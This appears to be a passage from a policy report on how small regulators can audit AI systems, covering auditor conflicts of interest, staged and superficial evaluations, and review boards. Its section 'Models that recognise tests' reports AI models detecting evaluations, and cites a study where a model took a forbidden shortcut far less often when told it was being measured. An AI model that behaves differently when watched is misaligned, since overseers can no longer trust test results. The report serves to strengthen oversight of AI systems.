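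Much of the evidence of pressure on auditors consists of allegations. Prosecutors alleged that Vale executives told a TÜV SÜD engineer to declare the Brumadinho dam stable "or risk losing the contract", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil prosecutor arrests employees of Vale German auditing firm*. The Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* reports that TÜV SÜD's staff saw that the dam fell short of the required stability factor, then switched to a new, faulty calculation instead of refusing to sign. TÜV SÜD denies the allegations.

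Another auditor, Tractebel, refused to certify the dam. Vale had hired Tractebel, a subsidiary of the French energy company Engie, to do so in September 2018, according to Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught*. Prosecutors said that Vale then stopped using Tractebel for regular inspections of the dam, citing differences over how to evaluate safety, and relied on TÜV SÜD instead. They called such pressure a "recurrent practice" at Vale, Insurance Journal (2019) reported. The prosecutors based their account of the dismissal on unnamed witnesses.

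The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) charged Vale with manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates from 2016 onwards. Its complaint also described an auditor that promised stability declarations in exchange for lucrative contracts. Vale settled without admitting or denying the charges, according to Claims Journal's *Brazilian Miner Vale to Pay $56 Million Over U.S. Regulator Dam Safety* (2023). The case record at NYU Law includes an allegation that Vale hid important information from its dam safety auditors, which could mislead even an honest auditor.

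TÜV SÜD responded that its declaration described the dam's condition at the time and came with a comprehensive report. Its Brazilian subsidiary had reported drainage problems as early as March 2018. A regulator that receives only the certificate would miss such warnings, so it should get the full report directly from the auditor.

Brazil's National Mining Agency had little chance of finding the problem itself. The country had at least 790 mining dams, and in 2018 the agency told prosecutors in an unrelated case that severe budget restrictions left it with few resources for field work (Jucá 2019, El País). Two years after the collapse, it still had only 30 inspectors (Mining Weekly, *Brazil mining agency to hire more inspectors*). Its director said that some dams went three or four years without a visit (Mining Magazine, *Brazil mining regulator adding inspection staff*). In Minas Gerais,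 the state with the most dams, the relevant division once had four staff (*Agência Nacional de Mineração aumenta o número de fiscais de barragens*).

Back-checks could have helped that small staff cover more dams. Outside engineers could have recalculated the stability of a random 20 percent of the dams, or 158 a year, mostly from documents. They would have needed new soil samples at some sites, because recalculating from false laboratory data would repeat the error.

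After the collapse, external auditors refused to renew the certificates for 13 Vale dams and four dikes. Safe To Work's *Vale fails safety certification for 17 dams and dikes* reports that they had reanalysed the available data with new models and more cautious assumptions about the strength of the material. This suggests that the certificates depended heavily on the auditors' judgement, which may have been too lenient before the disaster or too cautious after it. In either case, a regulator can learn very little from a certificate without knowing the assumptions behind it.

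### When telling the truth pays

A regulator can estimate whether its back-checks are enough. An auditor that considers only money will tell the truth when

q × d × L > G

where q is the share of audits that the regulator back-checks, d is the chance that a back-check exposes a false report, L is what the auditor loses if exposed, and G is what it gains by lying. The left side is the average cost of a lie to the auditor. Assume a back-check rate of 20 percent, a detection chance of 0.8 and a loss of US$50,000:

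0.20 × 0.8 × US$50,000 = US$8,000

The auditor does better by reporting truthfully if a false report would gain it less than US$8,000. Keeping a client is often worth more than that. If a lenient report brings three more yearly audits with a profit of US$10,000 each (also assumed), G is US$30,000 and the auditor does better by lying. To make honesty more profitable again, the regulator could back-check 75 percent of audits or raise the auditor's loss to US$187,500. It could also stop the lender from choosing its auditor, so that a lenient report no longer helps the auditor win the next contract.

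The US$600,000 budget described earlier includes four back-checks for six full audits, a rate of two-thirds. That raises the deterrent from US$8,000 to about US$26,700. Better pay can raise it further by giving auditors more to lose. An extra US$5,000 per audit would cost the regulator US$30,000 a year. A firm that does three of the six audits each year and expects to continue for five years would lose an extra US$75,000 if the regulator removed it. That would bring its total loss to US$125,000 and raise the deterrent to about US$66,700.

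A supplier that saves US$200,000 by hiding a fault could still offer the auditor a larger bribe, up to that amount. At the two-thirds rate, deterring a bribe of the full US$200,000 would take a loss of US$375,000, which probably requires a criminal penalty as well as removal from the register.

AI audits also need an allowance for false alarms. If a back-check has a probability e of wrongly finding that an honest auditor lied, the condition becomes q × (d − e) × L > G. With e at 0.1, the left side falls from US$8,000 to US$7,000. Heavy penalties would also deter honest auditors from taking the work, so the regulator should hear the auditor's explanation before imposing one.

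The formula assumes that auditors cannot predict which reports the regulator will check. The regulator should announce what share it will check, as in Gujarat, but choose the reports at random after auditors have filed them. When it catches a firm lying, it should also re-examine the firm's other recent reports, because the firm may have lied in several and would otherwise be penalized for only one.

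### Comparing the remedies

Each of the usual remedies changes a different part of the calculation.

| Remedy | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Central assignment | Leniency no longer wins the next contract | Needs several auditors; bribes remain possible |
| Levy funding | The company can't withhold the fee | Does little if the company still chooses the auditor |
| Rotation | Limits how much future work one client can offer | The company may choose a lenient successor |
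| Ban on consulting for clients | Removes side contracts as a reward | Small audit firms may need the income |
| Liability | Raises the auditor's loss | Depends on courts and on the auditor's assets |
| Publication | Lets outsiders find errors | Can show companies which auditors are lenient |

Central assignment deserves priority because it removes the auditor's main reason to please the client. The company should be able to object to an auditor with a conflict of interest, but not simply ask for another. Assignments can last longer than the one-year audits in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer periods where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and a single three-year term would suit the lender. If the audited system belongs to the government, a body outside the ministry concerned should choose the auditor, since a regulator may also want a favourable report.

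A levy can pay for this without a grant from the finance ministry. Spread equally over 200 systems, a US$600,000 budget comes to US$3,000 per system, though a bank should probably pay more than a small clinic. Brundage and colleagues also mention that insurers, regulators' funds and business customers could pay for frontier audits. They don't recommend a model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Insurers have a financial reason to want audits to be accurate about losses they would cover, but less reason to care about unfair refusals that never lead to a claim.

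Rotation looks weak on its own. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and false reports were still common. In the US, three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a law on company accounts and audits. At Brumadinho, the change of auditor was part of the problem. A better rule would forbid a company to dismiss an auditor during its term without the regulator's consent, and require any auditor that refuses to sign or loses a contract to tell the regulator why. The authorities would then learn of a refusal like Tractebel's within days, at almost no cost to them.

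The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also limits the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. A small country could copy that limit during the assignment and for a year afterwards. A complete ban on consulting might leave the country's two firms without enough work, so they should remain free to advise companies they don't audit.

Liability can be slow. The criminal case over the dam was still facing challenges in Brazil's Superior Court of Justice in June 2026 (Costa, 2026, *Brumadinho*). Engineers who had certified the dam were due to testify in Munich in December 2026, nearly eight years after the collapse (Nascimento, 2026, *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*). A small regulator can get a faster result by holding back part of the fee until the back-check is complete. It can also require insurance, so that a foreign audit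 firm can't escape a judgment by leaving.

Publication helps most when companies can't choose their auditor. If they can, they can use published pass rates to find a lenient one. The regulator should therefore publish how closely each auditor's results match the back-checks, alongside the reports. Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with power to withdraw accreditation. Countries that share a register could give this job to the register's staff.

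### The White House accord and its December 2026 deadlines

Six American companies are about to choose their own auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI company executives signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

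On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

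These terms leave most of the conflict of interest in place. The announced commitments do not include back-checks, so q is zero and so is the expected penalty from back-checks. Only the auditor's conscience, its reputation and the law protect the result. The prospect of future work gives an auditor a reason to be lenient, especially as Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar pressure on today's evaluators, who need good relations with developers to get access to future models.

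The deadlines are also awkward because the companies are to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards have to be in place, so an auditor may end up helping to write the standards it later checks. The board committee offers some protection because the external auditor reports to it as well as the internal teams. It would offer more if the committee alone could dismiss the auditor.

The companies could fix much of this without a new law. They could pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign auditors for two or three years. A different auditor could repeat a random fifth of the tests, and each auditor could write its own public summary. This would be easier to organise than the Gujarat experiment because it involves only six companies.

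A regulator in another country can't impose these terms, but it can ask who chose the auditor, who can dismiss it, what it examined and whether anyone repeated its work. If the lender used a chatbot built on one of these companies' models, its contract with the supplier could require the audit report. Until the regulator has good answers, it should treat a favourable report as a list of claims to check, much like a company's own declaration.

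### The case for letting companies choose

Companies can reply, with some justification, that auditors they choose know their systems better and can start sooner. An outsider may need weeks to understand how a frontier developer trains and monitors its models, and a company may share more with people it already trusts. A company can also sign a contract this month, whereas the Illinois audits are still more than a year away. Auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations employed only a few hundred people on safety evaluations of frontier AI, so a random draw could easily pick a team with the wrong skills.

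Reputation might also keep chosen auditors honest, particularly in a market with a few well-known firms. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, but add that recent American experience suggests these incentives are not enough without oversight. TÜV SÜD does not seem to have lacked knowledge of the dam at Brumadinho, if the account of its stability calculations is right.

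Auditors' need to know the system well is a good reason to give them long assignments and to draw lots only among auditors approved for that type of system. It is a weaker reason to let the company choose, because an assigned auditor will also know the system well by its second year. Speed is a better reason for company choice. A regulator that has no assignment system yet could accept company-chosen auditors for the first year if it receives the full reports directly, is told of every dismissal and starts back-checks immediately. For the lender's second audit, the regulator could ask the lender which approved auditors have a conflict of interest and draw one of the others by lot.

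## Detecting staged and superficial evaluations

An auditor chosen by lot and paid a fixed fee has little reason to lie, but the company still controls much of what that auditor sees. In a *staged evaluation*, the company arranges the test so that the result does not show how the system behaves in use. A *superficial evaluation* is too narrow, too short or too dependent on documents to find the faults that matter, even if nobody is hiding anything. A regulator often can't tell which it is looking at, but the same checks expose both.

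AI developers usually give outsiders confidential access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms rarely become public. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. In the lender's case, the supplier might choose the copy of the system, the test file and the week of the visit. An honest auditor could then report its findings accurately and still mislead readers.

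### The version tested and the version in use

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of equipping its diesel cars with software that recognised the official laboratory test. The software ran the full emission controls during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The laboratories' instruments worked and their staff reported the readings correctly. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

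A supplier of credit-scoring software could produce the same gap, possibly by mistake, by giving the auditor version 4.1 while the lender runs version 4.3.

In 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous chatbot answers and vote for the better one. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it differed from the one released to the public. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, but the leaderboard's operators said it should have made the difference clearer.

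*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. A few large developers could test many versions this way and publish only the best score, and nothing guaranteed that the listed version was the one customers could use. The leaderboard's operators disputed the paper, saying it contained factual errors and that developers who submit fewer models are not treated unfairly. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, so they also have a stake in the dispute.

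Picking the best of several results can mislead even if every test is accurate. Suppose the supplier has several versions, all of which approve northern applicants at 0.78 times the rate of similar applicants elsewhere. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a test result is typically about 0.04 above or below the true ratio. If the supplier tests three versions on separate samples and submits the best result, that result will average about 0.81, just above the regulator's minimum of 0.8. With 27 versions, it will average about 0.86.

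To prevent this, the regulator can require the supplier to name the version before the test and disclose every earlier test of that version and its alternatives. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend that the leaderboard publish all scores permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time.

A regulator can check with little effort whether a lender's system has changed since the audit. At the end of the audit, the auditor submits 200 invented applications and stores the scores. An official later submits the same applications to the lender's live system on a day the lender doesn't expect. A fixed scoring formula should return identical scores, so any difference means somebody has changed the system. The change may be a legitimate update, but the audit no longer covers the system in use.

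### Tests known in advance

Volkswagen's software could recognize the official emissions test because the test followed a published routine. Similarly, a chatbot developer that knows what kinds of questions to expect can train for them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a test drawn from similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. The experiment shows how much familiarity with a test can help, but the study doesn't show that either company trained on the data to raise its score.

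A regulator can detect whether a company has prepared its system for published test questions by mixing them with new ones of the same difficulty. If a government chatbot answers 92 of 100 published questions correctly but only 74 of 100 new ones, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Questions in local languages are useful because companies are less likely to have seen them. Ten teachers or social workers could write 20 questions each in a few days, which would give the regulator 100 for this audit and 100 for the next. Someone who didn't write the new questions should check that they aren't harder than the published ones.

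Auditors need an appointment to interview staff but not to use a public chatbot. The regulator should announce that it will test the live service during the year, without giving the date. The law may have to permit such tests, since submitting an invented loan application could otherwise count as fraud.

### Narrow scope and short deadlines

In January 2021 HireVue, an American company that sells software for assessing job candidates, announced that an outside audit had found no fairness problems in its assessments. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and wrote that it covered one narrow use. It did not examine the products that had attracted the most criticism, including those that analysed candidates' faces. The auditors may have done that job well, but customers who read only the announcement would have thought the audit covered much more.

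Developers can also narrow the scope of testing themselves. The child-welfare model, for example, scored groups of children whom its developers had left out of testing. The simplest way to find such a gap is to compare the test file with a month of real cases. If the lender's auditor tested only salaried applicants and 40 percent of real applicants are self-employed, the audit covers 60 percent of the people the system affects.

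Short deadlines narrow an audit too, because auditors drop whatever takes longest. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, down from several months for earlier models. One person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, said that some dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation can speed up existing tests, but it is less helpful for finding faults that nobody has thought to test for.

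The regulator should estimate for itself how long the audit will take and put a minimum number of days in the contract. It should also ask auditors to list the tests they wanted to run but couldn't. If the list is long, the regulator can pay for another week or limit the conclusion to the tests the auditors finished.

### Refused access: Samagra Vedika

The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to check who qualifies for welfare. It links records that seem to belong to the same person or household across government databases, including those for pensions, ration cards and vehicles. Names and addresses often vary between databases, so the software estimates how likely two records are to match, and officials or developers have to choose a cut-off for accepting a match. With a low cut-off, the system may attribute one family's car to another, making the second family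 appear too rich for assistance.

Al Jazeera documented such errors in an investigation with the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that funds journalism. Maher Bee's family could not get subsidised food because Samagra Vedika had wrongly recorded them as car owners. A senior official in the state's technology department defended the system as transparent and accountable.

Amnesty International (2024) spent a year trying to audit the system and could not finish. Telangana had bought the technology from a private company, Posidex Technologies, and public agencies refused requests for information, saying the technology was proprietary. Indian law allows an authority to release trade secrets if a larger public interest warrants it, but the authority did not consider whether there was such an interest. A reporter on the investigation described for the Pulitzer Center how files never arrived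 after an appeal authority ordered an official to hand them over.

Amnesty's researchers then planned to send invented records to EntityMatch, the general Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika is based. They could not afford the product, and buying it might also have required them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Even a successful test would have left doubts, because Telangana's system is not identical to the general product. According to Amnesty, outside investigations have almost always depended on the public agency having built or owned the technology, and some took over two years.

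A regulator with legal powers could learn a lot without seeing a system's code. It could demand a list of everyone removed from a welfare scheme in the past month for owning a car, choose 100 families at random and visit them. If 12 have no car, the system is probably wrong for between 7 and 20 percent of the people on the list. One official making five visits a day would finish in 20 working days. The result would be enough to justify stopping automatic removals while someone investigates, though it would not show whether the fault lies in the data or the matching, or how many ineligible families the system missed.

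Companies have also used anti-hacking laws and civil suits to stop outside auditors from collecting data, according to the researcher Deb Raji in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021). Raji wants regulators to arrange access for certified auditors. A small regulator can start by giving its auditors written authority to demand specific records, and logging each request, the answer and the reason for any refusal. A regulator without the power to demand records can use methods from Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025), a guide for people investigating public-sector systems from outside.

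### Documents in place of behaviour

An auditor who read only the rules for Buenos Aires's facial recognition system would have missed the thousands of searches for people who were not on the fugitive list. Those searches became known only after two civil society organisations, ODIA and CELS, challenged the system in court.

Document reviews are useful when they are labelled honestly. Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group, studied Sisbén IV, the country's system for classifying households, but had no access to its data or code. Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore count the work as a documentary analysis, not an audit. A company that received a similar review might call it an audit.

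Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, and that they mainly need access to people. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, also reports a concern that auditors who work alongside a company's staff may become too friendly to criticise it. A few formal interviews give a regulator most of the benefit of access to staff with little of that risk.

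In the lender's case, an auditor could pick ten refused applications and follow each from the application form to the final letter. If the lender's policy requires a human to review every refusal, the log should show who opened each file and for how long. The auditor can then ask those reviewers how often they overrule the system. Ten files are too few to estimate an error rate, but if nobody opened any of them, the lender probably isn't following its policy.

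Suppliers can also document the same model differently in different countries. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that suppliers can give European customers detailed documentation and everyone else the legal minimum, because the expensive work of building the model is already done. A regulator outside Europe should therefore ask for the European documentation. The supplier has already written it, so it can't easily refuse on grounds of cost.

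### Reports that nobody publishes

The Latin American child-welfare audit, which Eticas delivered in March 2020, was never published. In 2020 and 2021 Eticas also audited another country's public system for matching job seekers to vacancies, using three years of records from a database of more than 25,000 people, and that report was never published either. The auditors had good access and finished their work, but the public learned nothing about either audit until Galdon Clavell and Magaard described them years later, without naming the countries.

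A company that can suppress a report can commission several and publish the best, as with the leaderboard scores. Redaction can have a similar but milder effect. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with a right to publish their findings. Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo and the law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that they distrust this arrangement, and Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. Some redaction is reasonable, since publicly describing an unpatched security fault could help attackers, but the company shouldn't decide how much.

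Amnesty recommends that governments and companies register audits publicly in advance and publish the results. A small regulator can list the system, the auditor, the planned scope and the due date on its website, so anyone can see if a report is missing. The auditor should send the full report to the regulator before the company reviews it. The company can then correct factual errors and propose redactions, but the regulator should make the final decision and state how much it removed.

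### Models that recognise tests

Advanced AI models can often recognise a test without anyone designing them to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do it. In a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs. The figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

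A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would elsewhere, so the 96 percent is not the share of results that are wrong. In its own assessment, Anthropic found that in 43 percent of its automated audit transcripts, signs inside Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company barely estimated how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

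The evidence on direction is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a task that offered a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions included a line saying that the task measured its behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 percent). This was a few days' work on a single task, and the author calls it very tentative.

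*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use. It found a gap in the other direction, with all six doing worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its score, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, in one direction if the description was correct and in the opposite direction if it was wrong.

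An auditor can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. A good result shows that a model behaved well under the conditions of the test, and the auditor needs evidence from real use before concluding that it behaves well with customers. Krywko reports that Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is watching, while Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research group Transluce, objects that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. For a small regulator, that objection is a reason to use samples for common errors and keep running tests for rare, serious ones.

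The problem mainly affects chatbots and AI agents, because an ordinary credit-scoring formula can't detect a test on its own. Suppose an audit found that a government chatbot misleads 2 percent of users. An official can check this by reading 300 randomly chosen real conversations with the names removed. If the audit's figure is right, about six should contain a misleading answer. Twelve or more would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time, so finding that many would justify a closer look. At three minutes per conversation, the reading takes 15 hours.

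### Signs and affordable checks

The staff times in this table are assumptions for one audited system.

| Form | Sign | Affordable check | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong version | No version number; identical applications get new scores | Match version records and resubmit stored applications | 1 |
| Test known in advance | Much better results on published questions than on new ones | Unannounced test with unpublished questions in local languages | 5 |
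| Narrow scope | Large groups of users missing from the test file | Compare the file with a month of real cases | 2 |
| Refused access | "Not available", with no reason | Log the refusal and verify 100 decisions with the people affected | 20 |
| Too little time | No dates, or a long list of unfinished tests | Set a minimum in the contract and publish the days used | 0.5 |
| Documents only | Policies cited, but no cases | Follow ten cases through the logs and interview staff | 3 |
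| Withheld report | No report by the due date | Public list of audits, with reports sent directly to the regulator | 0.5 |
| Model recognises tests | Results differ between tests and real use | Read 300 live conversations and compare them with complaints and incidents | 2 |

The eight checks take a total of 34 days per audit, or 14 without the household visits. A regulator with six full audits a year would therefore need 84 days without the visits, less than half of one official's working year. It could reserve the visits for companies or agencies that refuse access.

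None of these signs proves that anyone cheated. A system can perform worse in use because customers have changed, and a small audit firm may forget to write down a version number. The regulator should ask for an explanation first, and treat missing information as a limit on what the audit establishes.

Complaints and incident reports are most useful for deciding where to look. If an auditor found almost no errors in the welfare system but 40 families in one district complain that their records list a car they don't own, an official should start with that district. A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence, especially in the lender's case.

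### A specimen report

Suppose the regulator receives this invented report on the lender's system. Every sentence is true, and the auditors are honest.

| Sentence in the report | What is missing |
|---|---|
| "In May 2026 we audited version 4.1 of the supplier's credit-scoring model." | The version the lender uses and its cut-off for refusing a loan |
| "The supplier gave us a test copy and a file of 1,200 applications from salaried applicants." | Who chose the file, and why it has no self-employed applicants |
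| "We reviewed the supplier's bias policy and repeated its main test." | Any test of the auditors' own; any real decisions; the results of earlier tests |
| "The work took three days." | The time the auditors asked for and the tests they left out |
| "Some commercially sensitive records were not available." | Which records, who refused them and why |
| "Northern applicants were approved at 0.91 times the rate of similar applicants elsewhere." | The number of applicants and approvals in each group, and the margin of error |
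| "We found no evidence of discrimination." | The versions and applicants this covers, and when it stops being valid |
| "The supplier has received the full report." | The regulator's copy and a public summary |

The regulator asks the lender for its version log and recent decisions. The log shows that the lender switched to version 4.3 in April, a month before the audit. A statistician then compares 1,000 northern applicants with 1,000 similar applicants from elsewhere, this time including the self-employed.

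| Applicants | North | Elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 328 of 600 approved | 360 of 600 approved | 0.91 |
| Self-employed | 62 of 400 approved | 140 of 400 approved | 0.44 |
| All | 390 of 1,000 approved | 500 of 1,000 approved | 0.78 |

The auditors' figure for salaried applicants still holds in the new version, but the overall ratio is 0.78, below the minimum of 0.8. With a sample of this size, that gap is too small by itself to show that the true overall ratio is below the minimum. The result for self-employed applicants is much clearer, since their true ratio is probably between 0.34 and 0.58.

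With the same three days of work, the auditors could have written an accurate conclusion: "Version 4.1 approved salaried northern applicants at 0.91 times the rate of similar applicants elsewhere, in a file the supplier chose. We did not test self-employed applicants or the lender's live system." They should also have said that the conclusion would expire if, for example, the model or the lender's cut-off changed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically once those no longer hold.

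### When the system is hosted abroad

Many suppliers run the system on their own computers in another country and send the lender only a score. Matching version records then provides little independent verification, because the regulator has to rely on the supplier to report which version is running. An inspector can't visit the supplier's office unannounced or seize its logs.

Unpublished questions still work once, but the supplier then has a copy of them, so the regulator should write new ones for the next audit. Resubmitting stored applications has a similar weakness, since a supplier could recognise them if it wanted to. Resubmitting them will still catch an undisclosed update by a supplier that isn't trying to hide anything. The official can also vary the invented applications slightly if the original scores came with enough detail to predict the new scores.

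The other checks work better because they rely on evidence inside the country. Lenders and welfare departments can be ordered to show their files on the people they refused or removed. Officials can use a public chatbot from an ordinary account, wherever its servers are. The local deployer can also be required to publish the audit's scope, dates and refusals, and can lose its licence if it does not.

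The regulator should require the lender to save what it sent to the supplier, the score that came back, the time, the stated version and the final decision. At an assumed 10 kilobytes per application, 100,000 applications a year take up one gigabyte, which fits on an inexpensive memory stick. The lender's contract should also require the supplier to give notice before each update and keep the old version available until the audit is finished. A supplier may refuse these terms from a single small lender, but several lenders, or a government that buys from the same supplier, could ask for them together.

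## Setting up an independent review board

An auditor can establish that the lender's system approves self-employed northern applicants at 0.44 times the rate of similar applicants elsewhere. Someone still has to decide whether the lender may keep using the system, and someone should find out why neither company noticed the gap. An independent review board can do either job, but the two jobs need different rules and, as far as possible, different people.

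### Approval and investigation

Research ethics committees are the closest model for approval. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony for the US Government Accountability Office, describes the American version, the institutional review board. It has at least five members from varied backgrounds, including a scientist and a non-scientist. Before a medical trial starts, the board can approve it, refuse it or require changes. To approve it, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that participants will give informed consent. It reviews the trial again at least once a year. A board for AI could, for example, let the lender's system approve loans automatically but require a loan officer to decide every refusal.

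The model for investigations is the air-accident authority. International rules known as Annex 13 require each state to have one that is independent of its aviation regulator, according to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026). SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes wording under which the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the lender's case, investigators would ask who accepted the update to version 4.3, what they tested beforehand and where applicants' complaints went.

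A panel that approved a system has a reason to find that its approval was sound. Newsday's *Investigating aircraft accidents, incidents* points out that aviation regulators have the same conflict because they are part of the safety chain. *Beyond Training* (2026) applies this to AI and warns that when companies, regulators and investigators are not separate, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

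### The fictitious medical study

Between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO investigators tested American ethics boards. They invented a company with a mailbox for an address, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device had no test history and matched several official examples of "significant risk" devices. The investigators sent the study to three commercial boards, which they picked because those boards required less initial paperwork.

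One board asked for minor edits, including a consent form that a ten-year-old could read, and approved the study by seven votes to none. In its minutes, the board described the device as "probably very safe". It had accepted a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the device, though a search of a public database would have shown otherwise. It never saw the results of the animal tests mentioned in the application.

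The other two boards asked such detailed questions about the evidence behind the application that the investigators gave up. One requested the animal results, and the other wanted the diagram the surgeon would use to mark incisions. Both boards worked entirely by email and neither noticed the forged licence, so they had no special talent for spotting fraud.

GAO also created a fake ethics board and advertised "Fast Approval!". A real company sent the board plans for a new site in a trial involving invasive surgery. The federal health department registered the fake board, then accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company. According to Kutz, three officials handled about 600 such filings a month, or roughly ten per person per working day, without checking whether the information was true.

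A test of three boards, chosen for their light paperwork, can't show how common such failures were. But Coast IRB, which approved the study, was an established business. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reported that it had about 300 active trials to transfer to other boards when it closed soon afterwards. Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told BioWorld that boards had no duty to check applicants' credentials, although Coast had since changed its policy. BioWorld also reported that the congressional committee that requested the test had worried that researchers chose whichever board was fastest and cheapest. The same conflict of interest arises when companies choose their own auditors.

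An AI board can guard against these failures cheaply. Its staff can check three factual claims in every application, such as the version number, the main test result and the supplier's licence, against original records. Once a year, the state's audit office can submit a fictitious application with a planted fault to test whether the board catches it. Having a single national board also stops companies from seeking out the most lenient board, though nobody can then compare its decisions with another board's.

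Ethics committees in poorer countries face more basic problems. In *Biomedical Research Ethics Committees in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2015), Silaigwana and Wassenaar reviewed earlier studies of these committees and found scarce resources, insufficient training and too little capacity to review research or monitor it after approval. Their review is better evidence of these shortages than of how many dangerous studies the committees approve. A country should still expect an AI board to have the same shortages, and should limit the board's caseload to what members can read properly.

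### Boards that companies create

Companies can also set up review boards, and Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known example. It began hearing cases in 2020 and reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on its social networks. Meta funds the board through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to cut the board's funding over a ruling it dislikes. Meta has committed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it has committed only to consider and respond to the board's wider policy recommendations.

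The board has made Meta change course. In 2021 it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but rejected an indefinite penalty, and Meta then set a term of two years. Later that year the board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment, but it had no legal power to demand the missing information. Nor could it veto Meta's decision, announced in January 2025, to end its fact-checking programme in the United States.

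A company board can be even weaker. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, an American maker of police equipment, voted 8–4 against a pilot of drones armed with Tasers. Axon announced plans for such drones anyway, and nine members resigned. The company then paused the project, so the resignations had some effect, but a board member can resign only once.

Such boards can settle disputes that a company refers to them, often faster than a court. They can't bind other companies, and a company that writes the charter can exclude the decisions that most affect its income. If the lender had its own ethics board, the regulator could use the board's minutes as evidence but should still decide for itself whether the system may refuse loans.

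### Law, members and appointments

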